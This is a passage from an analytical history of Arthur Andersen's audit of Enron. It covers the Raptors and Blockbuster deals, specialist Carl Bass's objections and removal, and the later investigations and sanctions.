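- Enron settled the options early, although they were "out of the money", meaning that Enron would have gained nothing by using them at the current share price.
- The same thing happened in three Raptors.

By the third early settlement, the auditors should have asked why Enron kept paying for protection and then giving it up, though a single one might have had an innocent explanation. The SEC found that Lowther and Odom had not been sceptical enough, and alleged the same of Duncan in its *Complaint* (2008).

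They also accepted Enron's description of the Raptors in its 2000 accounts. Enron wrote in a note that the terms of its dealings with the related party were reasonable compared with what it could have negotiated with outsiders. Under FAS 57, the disclosure standard Neuhausen had raised in 1999, a company may suggest this only if it can back it up. The SEC found that Enron had no reasonable basis for the claim and that Lowther should have known this. Readers of the accounts would have had no reason to suspect that LJM2 had got its money back before taking any risk. In early 2001 the team also let Enron offset the losses of weak Raptors against the spare capacity of stronger ones.

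Odom settled on the same terms as Lowther, so no court tested the SEC's findings about either man. Neither order mentions the specialists' objections. The SEC could fault the two partners on the terms of the transactions without showing that anyone had warned them.

### The Blockbuster venture

Bass also objected to Project Braveheart, a transaction unrelated to LJM2. In April 2000 Enron's broadband unit signed a 20-year exclusive contract with the video rental chain Blockbuster to deliver films on demand over the internet. According to the Department of Justice, Kevin Howard, an executive in the unit, admitted that by the fourth quarter the unit had generated no significant revenue and would miss its announced target by a wide margin. He and others then designed Braveheart, which let the unit book some of the profit it hoped to make from Blockbuster in future years.

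The SEC alleged that Enron set up a joint venture and transferred the Blockbuster contract to it. Enron then sold part of the income the contract was expected to bring in and immediately counted the proceeds as earnings. It could account for the sale this way only if it did not control the venture and outside investors had money at risk in it, conditions similar to those for keeping an SPE off the books. The outside investors were nCube, Thunderbird and CIBC, a Canadian bank.

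Enron recorded $53 million from Braveheart in the fourth quarter of 2000 and $58 million in the first quarter of 2001, a total of $111 million. According to the Department of Justice, this was most of the broadband unit's reported revenue in both periods. Blockbuster provided almost none of it. Next TV's *Blockbuster-Enron Deal Fades to Black* reported that the service had not gone beyond a trial in four cities. The contract ended on 9 March 2001, in the same quarter that Enron booked the $58 million.

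Nearly all of the profit came from CIBC. Sound & Vision's *Blockbuster Baffled by Enron Claims* reports that the bank invested $115.2 million and that Enron claimed a profit of $110.9 million, or 96% of that investment. In return, Enron promised CIBC almost all the earnings from its share of the venture for ten years. Blockbuster considered the project too small to list in its profit and loss statement. Its spokeswoman, Karen Raskopf, said, "I don't know how anyone could have been booking revenues".

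Prosecutors alleged that Howard, his colleague Michael Krautz and other Enron executives had secretly guaranteed all three investors a profit. If so, CIBC's money was a loan that Enron would have to repay with a return, yet Enron had booked it as profit. After the trial, the Department of Justice (2006) said the evidence had proved that Howard misled Andersen, and reported that the jury had acquitted Krautz on all five counts.

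Here too, Bass had reason to doubt the accounting even without knowing about any guarantee, because Enron wanted to show a gain of about $50 million in 2000 on a service that had hardly any customers. In 2001 he reminded a superior and fellow specialist in Chicago, probably John Stewart, that both of them "had expressed some concern about this deal", and added that the "client's proposed accounting nonetheless was sustained". He did not say who had made the decision.

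### What Enron hid from Andersen

Enron's officers hid promises that protected its outside investors from losses. In the Raptors, Fastow and others agreed that LJM2 would get its money back with a profit before any hedging began. In Braveheart, if the prosecutors were right, Enron guaranteed the investors a profit. In Chewco, a 1997 deal involving a pension fund's investment partnership, a side letter provided for the reserves that protected Barclays's money. Each time, the investor's money appeared to Andersen to be at risk when most or all of it was not.

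Six Andersen accountants, including Bass, Stewart and Neuhausen, told Batson's investigators they had not known about side agreements of this kind. Bass, Stewart and a third colleague said they would never have approved the accounting if they had known. Their statements covered Enron's SPE deals in general, and Bass had worked on the 1997 audit of JEDI, Chewco's partner, so his answer does not mean he had approved the Raptors.

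Batson accepted that Enron's officers had deceived Andersen, but he thought a court could still find that Andersen had overlooked obvious risks of such deception and should have designed its audit to catch it. The Chewco audit supports him. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Thomas H. Bauer, CPA* (2008), Bauer asked Enron for the documents on Chewco's funding, Enron refused, and he relied instead on what management told him. For the prepays, the disguised loans from banks, the SEC alleged that Duncan's team had made only limited and late attempts to get confirmation from the other parties.

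Asking LJM2 directly about side agreements would probably not have helped, because Fastow ran it and had secretly arranged them. But the auditors could have seen that something was wrong with the Raptors from the payments, which were not hidden.

### The memos that misreported Bass

Audit teams write memos to explain how they reached their conclusions. Partners and regulators who were not part of the discussion later rely on them. If a team writes that a PSG specialist supported the accounting, these readers have less reason to look into the question again.

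Enron's auditors in Houston wrote several memos about the Raptors, some of which, according to Fox News, falsely stated that Bass had supported aspects of the transactions. Fox News did not name the individual authors. The same team amended the memos in the autumn of 2001 to include his objections, which is good evidence that the first versions were wrong.

The files showed Bass supporting transactions that he had opposed, but it is harder to say whether the team misreported him on purpose. Specialists often answer one narrow question at a time, and an auditor in a hurry could have taken such an answer from Bass as support for the whole structure. But the mistake favoured the client, and the people who made it were those whose decisions his objections would have blocked. Andersen could have prevented it by having Bass sign any memo that cited his advice.

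## January to April 2001: Enron is kept as a client and Carl Bass is removed

By early 2001 two of the four Raptors could not pay Enron what they owed, and Enron wanted to keep the resulting losses out of its accounts. Andersen made its yearly decision on whether to keep Enron as a client before it had finished the audit for 2000.

### The retention meeting

Partners from the Enron engagement and the Chicago headquarters met on 5 February 2001. The next day Michael Jones, an Andersen partner, emailed a summary to David Duncan, the engagement partner, and Thomas Bauer, another partner on the audit. Michael Lowther, the concurring partner, attended these yearly meetings, so he was presumably there.

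The email became public in January 2002. The Independent's *Andersen considered dumping Enron a year ago* reported that the partners had thought about dropping the client, while Andersen said the meeting was a standard annual review. Both descriptions fit, because Andersen met every year to decide whether to keep the client, and the partners could discuss leaving without being alarmed. The email is more useful as a record of what they knew than as evidence of alarm.

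The partners knew a good deal about Enron's dealings with LJM, Andrew Fastow's partnerships. In a passage that Batson quoted, Jones described "significant" discussion of these dealings, including how much they mattered to Enron's income and how much they kept off its balance sheet. CNN Money (2002) reported that the partners also discussed Fastow's conflict of interest as both Enron's chief financial officer and LJM's manager, and that they called some of Enron's earnings "intelligent gambling". According to Fox News, they were also concerned about how much Fastow was earning from LJM. Batson found evidence that Fastow was trying to keep that figure from Enron's board.

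The engagement team's slides for the partners also included its calculations of how much of Enron's income came from particular accounting methods, and how much income and cash flow Enron had obtained in 2000 from dealing with LJM and with Whitewing, another off-the-books entity.

According to the Los Angeles Times (2002), the partners also discussed "whether there would be a perceived independence issue solely considering our level of fees". They estimated that audit and consulting work for Enron could bring in $100 million a year, nearly double the $52 million Enron had paid in 2000. That would have been only about 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but as much as four average Andersen offices brought in.

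They were right to think about appearances. The profession's own standard, which Batson cites, told auditors to be independent in fact and also to avoid situations that might lead outsiders to doubt their independence. But they discussed how the fees would look to others rather than whether the fees were already affecting the firm's judgement, which is a harder question for the people who earned them to answer.

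Fox News reported that the partners decided to keep Enron and thought the firm could manage the risks of Enron's business practices. One partner's summary is not enough to show whether the prospect of $100 million decided the matter, since any client review would cover both fees and risks. Joseph Berardino, Andersen's chief executive, told CNN that he did not know the results of the meeting, although Enron was one of the firm's largest audit clients. He said everyone involved "understood the risk and issues and decided we should go forth".

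Jones ended with a list of things to do. One was to suggest that Enron's board set up a special committee to review whether the LJM deals were fair to Enron, or find some other assurance, such as competitive bidding. This was better than the safeguard Duncan obtained in 1999, when he asked only that Enron's leaders discuss and approve Fastow's first partnership. A special committee would have had to look at the terms of the deals, and rival bids would have given the auditors independent evidence of the price.

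In 1999 Duncan had made approval a condition of Andersen's accepting the venture, but in 2001 the partners agreed to keep Enron and left the special committee as a suggestion. That suggestion also did not address whether the accounting was right even if the terms were fair, a question the specialists in the Professional Standards Group (PSG) had been pressing.

Enron announced on 31 October 2001, nearly nine months after the meeting, that its board had set up a special committee on the related-party deals.

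### What the audit committee heard a week later

When the audit committee met on 12 February, the engagement team reused a slide from the retention meeting. Andersen's partners had seen a version stating that applying GAAP to Enron's structured transactions often required "extreme" judgement. The directors' version had "significant" instead. Duncan's typed notes suggest that he may have said "extreme" aloud, but the word was not in the directors' papers.

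The team also left out the figures it had shown its own partners a week earlier. So the directors learned that Enron's accounting required difficult judgements, but not how much of its profit depended on them. Andersen owed them more than that, especially under SAS 90, an auditing standard that applied to Enron's 2000 accounts. It required the auditor to have an "open and frank" discussion with the committee about the quality of a client's accounting, not just its acceptability.

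Enron's officers also withheld information from the committee, which had to review the year's dealings with LJM2, Fastow's second partnership. In early February the officers, with help from in-house lawyers, deleted Enron's repurchases of assets from LJM2 from the draft presentation. The repurchases cast doubt on the original sales. If Enron sells an asset to LJM2, reports a profit and then buys the asset back, LJM2 looks less like a buyer than a lender holding the asset as security. Several directors told Batson that the repurchases would have made them suspicious.

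Jordan Mintz, general counsel of Enron's finance group, defended the omission by saying the board had had "a substantial opportunity" to ask questions. Herbert Winokur, an Enron director, took the opposite view when asked about a different LJM matter, saying management had to tell him what he should know.

The audit committee was poorly equipped to ask the right questions anyway. Its meeting covered nine subjects in an hour and 35 minutes, or about ten minutes each on average, and one of them was the annual report on executives' use of company aircraft. One member, Wendy Gramm, testified that she had taken a single accounting course as an undergraduate, though a fellow director considered her very qualified in the field. In the board's recent self-assessment, one director had written that it was too large and lacked skills in "very sophisticated finance".

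Giving the board fuller information might therefore not have changed much. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that the board had knowingly allowed high-risk accounting, and the directors had done nothing in February 1999 when Duncan's team gave them a sheet of high-risk ratings. But Andersen also had a figure for the share of Enron's profit that depended on disputed methods, which would have been harder to ignore than the ratings.

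The next morning the committee met privately for ten minutes and recommended Andersen for another year. The audit was almost complete by then. Enron's formal letter to Andersen about the 2000 accounts, which the Department of Justice published, is dated 23 February.

### Two Raptors cover for the other two

The accounts for 2000 already depended on treating the four Raptors as one. Raptor I alone hedged investments worth a total of $734 million. As the hedged investments lost value, the Raptors owed Enron more. They held mostly Enron shares, whose price was also falling, so they had less to pay with. The shares had traded above $80 less than a year before the bankruptcy, but by the spring of 2001 they were worth a little over $50.

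When a debtor can no longer pay in full, the creditor has to write down the debt and report a loss. Raptors I and III had reached that point, but Raptors II and IV had more than they needed. Enron wanted to use the surplus in II and IV to offset the shortfall in I and III, which is called pooling.

Suppose, using invented figures, that Raptors I and III are short by $200 million and $100 million, while Raptors II and IV have surpluses of $180 million and $150 million. If Enron assesses each entity separately, it must report a loss of $300 million. The surpluses do not reduce that loss because they are only a cushion against future claims on Raptors II and IV. If Enron pools all four, the $330 million surplus covers the whole shortfall and Enron reports no loss.

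Enron did this twice, first for the end of 2000 and again for the first quarter of 2001. The SEC found in its order on Lowther that he and the engagement team had improperly allowed it both times, which let Enron avoid significant charges. The first time was more serious for Andersen because the year-end figures were part of the audited accounts, so the firm could have withheld its opinion if Enron had refused to change them. Auditors only review quarterly figures, which is a lighter check than an audit.

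According to testimony at Andersen's 2002 trial, Enron was trying to avoid a $300 million loss in the first quarter of 2001. Enron's reported net income for 2000 averaged about $245 million a quarter, so a $300 million charge could have wiped out most or all of a typical quarter's profit, depending on tax.

### Why Stewart and Bass said no

Duncan took the case for pooling to the PSG. The case had some merit. A bank that lends to four companies can reasonably consider their combined assets if they have guaranteed one another's debts, and LJM2 was the outside investor in all four Raptors.

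John Stewart and Carl Bass rejected Enron's plan. Their colleague Benjamin Neuhausen testified that they had concluded it "did not change the requirement needed for entities to be reported separately", Fox News reported.

The report gave their conclusion without the reasoning, but the argument follows from how Enron had set up the Raptors. Enron kept each Raptor off its books on the ground that it was a separate entity with its own outside capital at risk. In effect, it wanted to treat the four as one entity once two of them could not pay. But if they were separate, the spare value in Raptor II belonged to Raptor II and its owners, and an independent owner would not use it to support a failing Raptor without being paid for the risk. If LJM2 was willing to let Enron use that value for little payment, it was not behaving like an independent owner, which weakened the case for leaving any of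 the Raptors off Enron's books.

Duncan's team disregarded the advice. Neuhausen testified that he thought Duncan had "pushed to excess on aggressive interpretation". Neuhausen was a partner at Andersen, which had dismissed Duncan and was itself on trial, so it suited the firm for Duncan to take the blame. But the prosecutors, who were trying to convict the firm, gave much the same account. Their indictment alleged that the Enron team had "directly contravened the accounting methodology approved by Andersen's own specialists", the Los Angeles Times reported, and they cited this as a motive for Andersen to destroy documents.

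Neuhausen's reported testimony was about the first quarter of 2001. It is less clear whether the team asked the PSG about the year-end version before accepting it. If it did not, Andersen approved the pooling in the audited accounts without consulting the people who rejected the same idea a few weeks later. Otherwise, the team overruled them twice.

### Not a "substantive fix"

The audit team then approved a different way of dealing with the Raptors' losses. Bass disagreed with this one too, and testified that it was not a "substantive fix".

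Fox News did not describe the method, but it was most likely Enron's restructuring of the Raptors that spring, which added another 12 million Enron shares, worth more than $600 million, to them. The SEC found that Enron was still offsetting the Raptors against one another in the first quarter, so the restructuring seems to have kept the pooling and backed it with more shares.

The best defence of the team's decision is probably that the new shares improved the Raptors' ability to pay, which pooling alone had not done. An auditor who asked only whether the Raptors could cover their debts at the end of the quarter might have been satisfied.

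The problem was that Enron had supplied the shares. Vincent Kaminski, the head of Enron's research group, told Batson's investigators that the Raptor hedges were like home insurance that a mortgage company requires and the homeowner buys from his wife. The mortgage company might well object, because the risk has not moved to anyone else. By the same comparison, the restructuring was like giving the wife more of the couple's savings after the house had caught fire, so that she could pay the claim.

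Enron put in more than $600 million of stock to avoid reporting a loss of about $300 million, if the figure from the trial is right. The two sums need not match, because the first is the market value of the shares and the second is one quarter's charge. Enron may also have wanted a margin in case its share price fell further. Its shareholders still bore the loss on the investments, but the accounts did not show it.

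Enron's officers relied on an earlier resolution instead of asking the board to approve the new shares. The resolution allowed management to deal in derivatives on up to 50 million Enron shares at any one time. On 22 March Joel Ephross, an Enron lawyer, wrote to a colleague that it was "exactly what we are looking for, except that the capacity looks short". He later testified that the conclusion was that they could use it. Batson thought a court could hold Rex Rogers, the in-house lawyer responsible for Enron's SEC filings, liable for failing to tell the board about the restructuring.

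The directors therefore had no occasion to ask Andersen what it thought of the new shares. Andersen was about to remove Carl Bass, the specialist who had objected, from the account.

### Enron asks for another reviewer

According to AccessWDUN's *Andersen partner testifies Duncan bent Enron rules* (2002), Enron learned of Bass's objections in March 2001 and asked Andersen to stop consulting him on its books. Richard Causey, Enron's chief accounting officer, insisted on the change. Duncan's lawyer, Robert Giuffra, said Enron officials had complained to Duncan. The complaint was that Bass was too "cynical" about Enron's transactions. An Andersen executive wrote in his notes, "Client sees need to replace Carl", a line the House Energy and Commerce Committee made public in April 2002.

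Bass defended himself by email, Fox News reported. He wrote that there seemed to be "some sort of assertion" that he had a problem with Causey or somebody else at Enron, and that this problem gave him a "caustic and inappropriate slant" in dealing with the company's questions. He also wrote that he was "perplexed as to how the client even knows I was consulted" about the Raptors.

The question was reasonable. Bass said that he had not complained to Enron himself, so Enron must have heard about his views from somebody else, most likely at Andersen. This may have been innocent, since auditors often tell a client why they are turning down a proposal, and blaming a specialist in Chicago is an easy way to avoid a quarrel. Somebody on the team may also have named Bass because he expected Enron to push back. The published emails do not show which it was.

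Either way, Enron knew which partner doubted the accounting and had formed a view of his attitude. It could therefore complain about him instead of answering an argument about whether the Raptors could be pooled. By his own account, Bass had already lost the audit of an Enron subsidiary in this way in 1999.

Clients sometimes have good reason to complain about a reviewer. A specialist who has made up his mind before reading the papers gives poor advice, and Bass admitted that he was jaded about the Raptors. But the accounting conclusion was not peculiar to him. Stewart had reached the same one on pooling, and Neuhausen later testified that Duncan had gone too far. Batson also quotes an email that he lists as Stewart's, sent to Bass on 4 February 2000 about the design that became the Raptors: "I believe this SPE is nonsubstantive." (This also makes it likelier that Bass's own emails from that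 week, in which he raised the same doubt, were about the Raptors.)

Enron is not reported to have asked for Stewart's removal, although he agreed with Bass. Replacing Bass would have changed the advice if his attitude had been distorting it. Stewart's agreement gave Enron little reason to expect a different answer on the merits, though it could still hope for a specialist who would argue less.

Bass testified that Duncan told him he had appealed to Enron on Bass's behalf, but that Causey had refused to change his mind. This is Duncan's account as reported by Bass, and Duncan had a motive to present himself to Bass as an ally. But it may well be true. Bass's removal helped Duncan in the short run, but an experienced partner would have known how bad it would look for a client to pick its own reviewers.

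Even if Duncan did argue for Bass, it was a mistake to appeal to Causey, who had no authority over Andersen's staff, because doing so treated the decision as Causey's. Andersen could have told Enron that the firm chose its own specialists. Enron might have threatened to change auditors, but that would have been risky for Enron too, because lenders and rating agencies would have asked why a company with such complicated accounts was doing so.

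The PSG itself eventually took Bass off Enron matters. Fox News did not report which of its members made the decision or why. The group served the whole firm, so Enron's fees should have mattered less to it than to the partners in Houston. But it removed its own specialist soon after he had helped it reach a conclusion that Enron disliked. Its members may have thought that their advice was not binding anyway, and that a reviewer whom the client distrusted could achieve little. Removing him would have been a practical way to avoid further conflict, but it would also have taught Enron that complaints worked.

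Bass testified that he was upset for two reasons. Enron was Houston's largest engagement and a high-profile one, so losing it was a professional blow. He also objected to having "a client telling the firm basically who or who not" to consult. The second complaint matters more for judging the firm. A client that can have a strict reviewer replaced does not need to persuade anyone. Even if the firm keeps the same consultation procedure, its answers will become more lenient as strict reviewers leave. The remaining reviewers can also see what happened to their colleague, which may make them less willing to object.

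### What is known about the consultations that followed

It is not clear how much the advice on Enron changed after Bass was removed. Stewart and Neuhausen, who had both opposed Duncan's approach to the Raptors, remained in the PSG, so it still had people willing to object. Neither the testimony nor the emails that reached the press identify a successor to Bass or describe a question on which one gave Enron a more lenient answer.

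Bass had also objected more often than any other specialist. His removal left the engagement team consulting Lowther and the practice director, Michael Odom, who had both accepted the Raptors from the start.

Bass's removal probably also made it harder to catch the Houston team's memos that misreported his views. A specialist still working on Enron might have come across one when the next question arose, but Bass no longer had any reason to see the files.

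In August 2001 Andersen told Enron's audit committee that it regarded independence as the cornerstone of its profession and the only sound basis for its continued success, according to the minutes that Batson cites.

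## August 2001 to 2008: what the investigations established about who overruled whom

In August 2001, about five months after Andersen stopped consulting Carl Bass about Enron, Sherron Watkins, an Enron executive who had once worked for Andersen, told a partner at the firm that she suspected fraud at Enron. She thought the company was using special purpose entities (SPEs) to disguise its financial condition. The partner passed her concerns around the firm, and they reached the Enron audit team, which had also been warned that Enron might have undisclosed side agreements. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Indictment* (2002), in which a grand jury charged Andersen with obstruction of justice, describes both sets of warnings.

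### Bass's objections go into the files

By late September, members of the Professional Standards Group (PSG) were discussing Enron's accounting again, this time with Nancy Temple, one of Andersen's lawyers. Andersen described these discussions in its rebuttal of the indictment, which Baird and Picker reprint, and added that the Houston team's work was then "coming under scrutiny by senior accountants within the firm". Bass's view of the Raptors seems to have prevailed in these weeks, because that autumn the Houston team added his objections to its memos, which had earlier listed him as a supporter.

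Andersen had hired a New York law firm on about 9 October to handle litigation over Enron, so whoever corrected the files probably expected outsiders to read them. The corrections protected the specialists but hurt the firm, because they showed that it had gone ahead against a specialist's advice, and the Houston team had no obvious reason to invent them.

On 16 October Enron announced a loss of $618 million for the third quarter. It told analysts separately that it was reducing shareholders' equity by about $1.2 billion. Much of that reduction corrected an error that Andersen had let through. Enron had given the Raptors shares in return for notes and had added the notes to equity, when the rules required it to deduct them.

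Andersen also advised Enron against calling several of its charges "non-recurring" in a press release, because it saw no basis for saying that they would not recur. Enron kept the word. According to the indictment, Andersen recorded its objection in its files in case of litigation but did nothing to correct the public statement.

### The restatement

On 8 November Enron announced a restatement, a correction of its published accounts, going back to 1997. The restatement brought Chewco, JEDI and the LJM1 subsidiary behind the Rhythms hedge into Enron's accounts. The Texas State Board of Public Accountancy's complaint gives the effect of Chewco and JEDI for each year.

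| Year | Profit removed, Chewco and JEDI | Profit removed, Rhythms hedge | Debt added, Chewco and JEDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | $28 million | none | $711 million |
| 1998 | $133 million | none | $561 million |
| 1999 | $153 million | $95 million | $685 million |
| 2000 | $91 million | $8 million | $628 million |

Together the two corrections removed 28% of the profit Enron had reported for 1999 and 10% of the profit for 2000.

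According to the Texas Court of Appeals' decision in *Texas State Board of Public Accountancy v. Carl Bass* (2012), in 2001 Thomas Bauer, the partner who had audited Enron's side of the Chewco deal, saw for the first time a side agreement that clearly showed Chewco had too little independent capital. He told Enron's management that it would have to restate. The specialists' objections did not bring about the restatement.

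The three entities did not include the Raptors, which the PSG had fought over hardest. Enron had closed them in September and reported the loss in its third-quarter results. In 2008, more than six years later, the SEC found that Enron should have consolidated the Raptors and should not have pooled them.

### The shredding case and the sanctions

On 23 October 2001, days after the SEC opened an inquiry, Andersen's Houston team began destroying Enron papers and emails. The team stopped after the SEC served a subpoena on 8 November. David Duncan, the engagement partner, pleaded guilty to obstruction in April 2002, and in June a jury convicted the firm. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction in 2005 because the trial judge had let the jury convict without finding that Andersen's people knew they were doing wrong or had a particular official proceeding in mind. The court did not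 find Andersen innocent or consider whether Enron's accounts were right. Prosecutors chose not to try the firm again, and Duncan withdrew his plea.

The reversal came too late to save the firm. Andersen had lost its Texas licence on 16 August 2002 and had to pay a $1,000 penalty, the legal maximum, under the Texas State Board of Public Accountancy's *Board Order* (2002). The firm had agreed to these terms in the board's *Agreed Consent Order*, which settled the matter whatever the outcome of the criminal case.

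The partners' sanctions for the audits themselves came in January 2008. Duncan consented to a permanent injunction against breaking the main anti-fraud provision of US securities law and to a permanent bar on practising as an accountant before the SEC. The SEC denied Michael Lowther, the concurring partner, the right to practise before it, and disciplined Michael Odom, the practice director. It barred Bauer for three years, according to CBS News' *Accountants, Texas Board Still At Odds Over Enron*.

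The charge against Lowther required repeated unreasonable conduct that broke professional standards. Going against the PSG's advice did not in itself breach those standards, so the SEC did not need to decide whether anyone had overruled the specialists.

### The charges against Bass

Bass also faced charges from the state licensing board, though not from the SEC. The Texas State Board of Public Accountancy's *Texas Board Seeks Disciplinary Action Against Seven Accountants Involved in Enron Case* (2005) named him with Bauer and five others. The case concerned his work before he joined the PSG, when he was the engagement partner for the audits of JEDI for 1997 and 1998 and joint engagement partner for the Enron subsidiary that managed JEDI.

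Andersen's opinion on JEDI's 1997 accounts was dated 29 April 1998, two months after its opinion on Enron's. The Texas State Board of Public Accountancy alleged that information had by then come to Bass's team which he should have passed to the Enron engagement team:

- Banks had financed all of Chewco's original capital.
- JEDI had paid money to Chewco at the same time as the supposedly independent capital came in.
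- An Enron employee, Michael Kopper, appeared to control Chewco.

The board also calculated that Kopper and an associate had invested $125,128 in Chewco on 30 December 1997 and had recovered more than that by 8 January, through a $141,438 management fee. It was therefore accusing Bass of failing to notice that Chewco had an outside investor with little or nothing at risk, a weakness he later suspected in other Enron entities.

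The two administrative law judges who heard the case called the accountants "able auditors" who had made serious mistakes of judgement, mainly by relying on what Enron's managers told them without checking it. They recommended an admonishment, a penalty and costs for Bass and Bauer, but in June 2008 the board revoked both men's licences. It argued that the recommended sanction was too light given the judges' findings of serious violations, especially on an audit that Andersen had rated as high-risk.

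In 2010 a state district judge voided the revocations, holding that the board had broken the state's open meetings law by meeting privately with its lawyer while considering the cases. The Texas Court of Appeals reversed her decision in February 2012 and sent the case back. It ruled on the meetings and did not decide whether Bass deserved to lose his licence. It is unclear how his remaining challenge ended.

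Some accountants thought the board should not have acted against Bass. Bob Jensen, a former accounting professor, told the Associated Press, in the report CBS News carried, that Bass "should be given a medal". Wayne Shaw of Southern Methodist University said boards rarely revoke licences over flawed audits unless the accountants were complicit or totally disregarded accepted procedures. William Treacy, the board's executive director, answered that thousands of people had lost their savings, jobs and pensions.

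Bass could have audited JEDI poorly and still criticized the Raptors well. He may have learned from experience or had better information the second time. His position had also changed, because in 1998 he needed Enron's cooperation to finish an audit, and in the PSG he did not. His record alone cannot show which of these mattered most, but it is a reason not to treat the dispute as one between honest specialists and dishonest auditors.

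### Did the Houston team overrule the specialists?

"Overruled" could mean that the team defied the PSG, that it misreported the PSG's views, or that Duncan heard the advice and decided against it, as he was entitled to do. The evidence for each meaning varies by transaction.

The prosecutors charged that the team had "directly contravened" the PSG's method. They also wrote in the indictment that it had advised Enron in the spring of 2001 in "opposition to the views of its own experts", which almost certainly refers to the pooling of the Raptors. The wording suggests that the PSG had issued a ruling and that the team had defied it.

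The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Offers Motive as Andersen Trial Begins* put it more mildly, reporting that Bass was expected to testify that Duncan and others had ignored his advice. The difference matters because a team can ignore advice without breaking the firm's rules. The prosecutors did not have to prove that the PSG's view was binding, since they had charged Andersen with obstruction and the accounting dispute only helped to explain the motive.

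The audit team told Enron that pooling was acceptable, although the specialists in Andersen's Professional Standards Group (PSG) said it was not. Benjamin Neuhausen's testimony gave the prosecutors good support for this account. In its rebuttal, Andersen answered the shredding allegations office by office but did not contest the claim about the PSG. That is not an admission, since the rebuttal dealt with the crime charged, but it would have been a natural place to deny the claim.

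The Raptor memos that wrongly cited Bass's support are the evidence that the team misreported the PSG's views. If the team did this on purpose, it must have thought that a specialist's agreement would influence people who read the file. The misreporting may also have done more harm than open defiance. Lowther might have looked harder at the Raptors if the memos had recorded Bass's opposition, though it is not known whether he relied on the memos. Misreporting cannot explain the pooling decision, because there the team had argued with the PSG directly and lost.

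The PSG arguably only advised, because Andersen needed Lowther's agreement to issue an opinion but apparently did not need the PSG's. On this view, the partners used authority the firm had given them, and "overruled" wrongly suggests that they broke a chain of command. But that authority does not excuse a bad decision, and it made the partners more clearly answerable for the result.

Duncan's own side is hard to reconstruct. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce called him to its hearing on 24 January 2002, where he declined to answer questions, citing his right not to incriminate himself. He then signed a cooperation agreement with his guilty plea, so he testified at Andersen's trial as a prosecution witness. There is something to be said for him all the same:

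- Lowther and Odom agreed with him on the Raptors.
- He took the pooling question to the PSG when he could have avoided it.
- He pressed Enron to disclose more about its prepays, the disguised bank loans.
- He told Bass that he had appealed to Enron on Bass's behalf.

In the last two cases, though, Enron refused and Duncan gave way, when he could have threatened to withhold the audit opinion.

Andersen's main defence of its accounting was that Enron had deceived it, and this defence has some merit. Bauer did not see the Chewco side agreement until 2001, and Andrew Fastow hid his side agreements on the Raptors. But the judges in the Texas case concluded that fraud by Enron's managers or others was not the main cause of the auditors' failures. The auditors had access to documents with evidence that Chewco lacked the required capital.

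Deception also does not explain the pooling. The shortfalls in two Raptors and the surpluses in two others were visible without knowledge of a side agreement. The PSG and the team disagreed about what the rules allowed.

Andersen declined to let its staff speak to the investigators appointed by Enron's board, so William Powers and Raymond Troubh could not say why the auditors had missed the failures in Enron's controls over the LJM deals.

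"Overruled" is a fair description of the pooling decision, but "disregarded" is more exact because no known rule required the team to follow the reviewers' advice. "Overruled" is a poor description of the 1999 argument over LJM1, because Duncan agreed with Neuhausen that LJM1 was a bad idea. It is not known who decided against Bass on the Blockbuster venture.

### What a binding veto would have stopped

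The table compares Enron's main misstatements with the specialists' known objections, to show which misstatements the PSG might have prevented if Andersen had let it block an audit opinion until the client changed its accounts.

| Misstatement | Specialists' known objection | Likely effect of a veto |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling the Raptors, first quarter of 2001 (about $300 million of losses) | John Stewart and Bass rejected it | Stopped |
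| Pooling the Raptors, end of 2000 | None known before the audit opinion | Stopped only if the team had to ask |
| Leaving the Raptors off the books in 2000 | Stewart doubted early on that the entity was substantive | Probably stopped or redesigned |
| Blockbuster venture ($111 million) | Bass and a colleague expressed concern | Possibly stopped |
| Rhythms hedge ($103 million of profit) | Conflict of interest and disclosure only | Missed |
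| Chewco and JEDI ($405 million of profit) | None known | Missed |
| Nahanni ($500 million of cash flow) | None known | Missed |
| Prepays (over $5 billion of borrowing) | None known from the PSG | Missed |

Giving Andersen's technical reviewers a veto would have mattered most for the Raptors, which the Powers Report found had kept almost $1 billion of losses out of Enron's accounts. A veto would probably not have caught any of the three entities in the November 2001 restatement.

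The specialists could judge only the questions that reached them, on the facts they had. A veto would not have uncovered Enron's side agreements, which were the audit team's job to find. According to the Texas State Board of Public Accountancy, Bauer should have considered disclaiming an opinion, meaning declining to give one, when Enron refused to hand over Chewco's documents. Any engagement partner could have done that without the PSG's involvement.

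A veto would also have given partners a reason to consult the specialists less, or to ask them narrower questions. Andersen would therefore have needed a list of matters that teams had to refer to the specialists, and someone to check that they did. Enron would have adapted too, perhaps by leaving LJM2's money in the Raptors to meet the three percent test.

In March 2002, Andersen's lawyers told the Justice Department that the firm would adopt reforms proposed by Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve. Their letter, which Baird and Picker reprint, said the reforms included "greater centralization and control of audit teams". The lawyers presented this as a way to prevent more shredding, but it would also have strengthened the specialists' position. The firm collapsed before the reforms could be tested.

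### The six failure points

The investigations and the trial evidence point to six places where Andersen's internal review of Enron gave way.

1. The specialists' advice was not binding. After Stewart and Bass rejected the pooling, Duncan's team could still approve it, and no one in the PSG had the power to hold up the accounts.

2. The engagement team wrote the record of the advice. Andersen's document policy of February 2000 told the engagement partner and manager to keep only information that was essential "to support our conclusions", and to destroy drafts. A specialist's dissent supports the opposite conclusion, so it could easily drop out of the file. PSG members also discarded Enron material in October 2001, after Temple reminded them of the policy, though one partner first checked that she would keep a paper copy.

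3. The client learned who had objected. The prosecutors noted that Andersen's team had its own workspace in Enron's offices and did internal as well as external auditing there. Bass was based in Houston too, according to the Los Angeles Times. In that setting it would have been hard to keep a specialist's name from the client unless the firm had a rule about it.

4. The client could have a reviewer removed. Richard Causey, Enron's chief accounting officer, complained about Bass, and Andersen took him off Enron matters. When Watkins's warning circulated in August, the specialist who had objected most often to Enron's accounting was no longer working on it.

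5. The people who earned from the client helped decide whether to keep it. Partners from Chicago attended the retention meeting in February 2001, but they relied on the engagement team's own account of the risks. They had reason to be wary of it. According to the indictment, senior management had reviewed the team in 2000 and rated it only 2 on a scale where 5 was best. Andersen kept the client, and Duncan stayed in charge.

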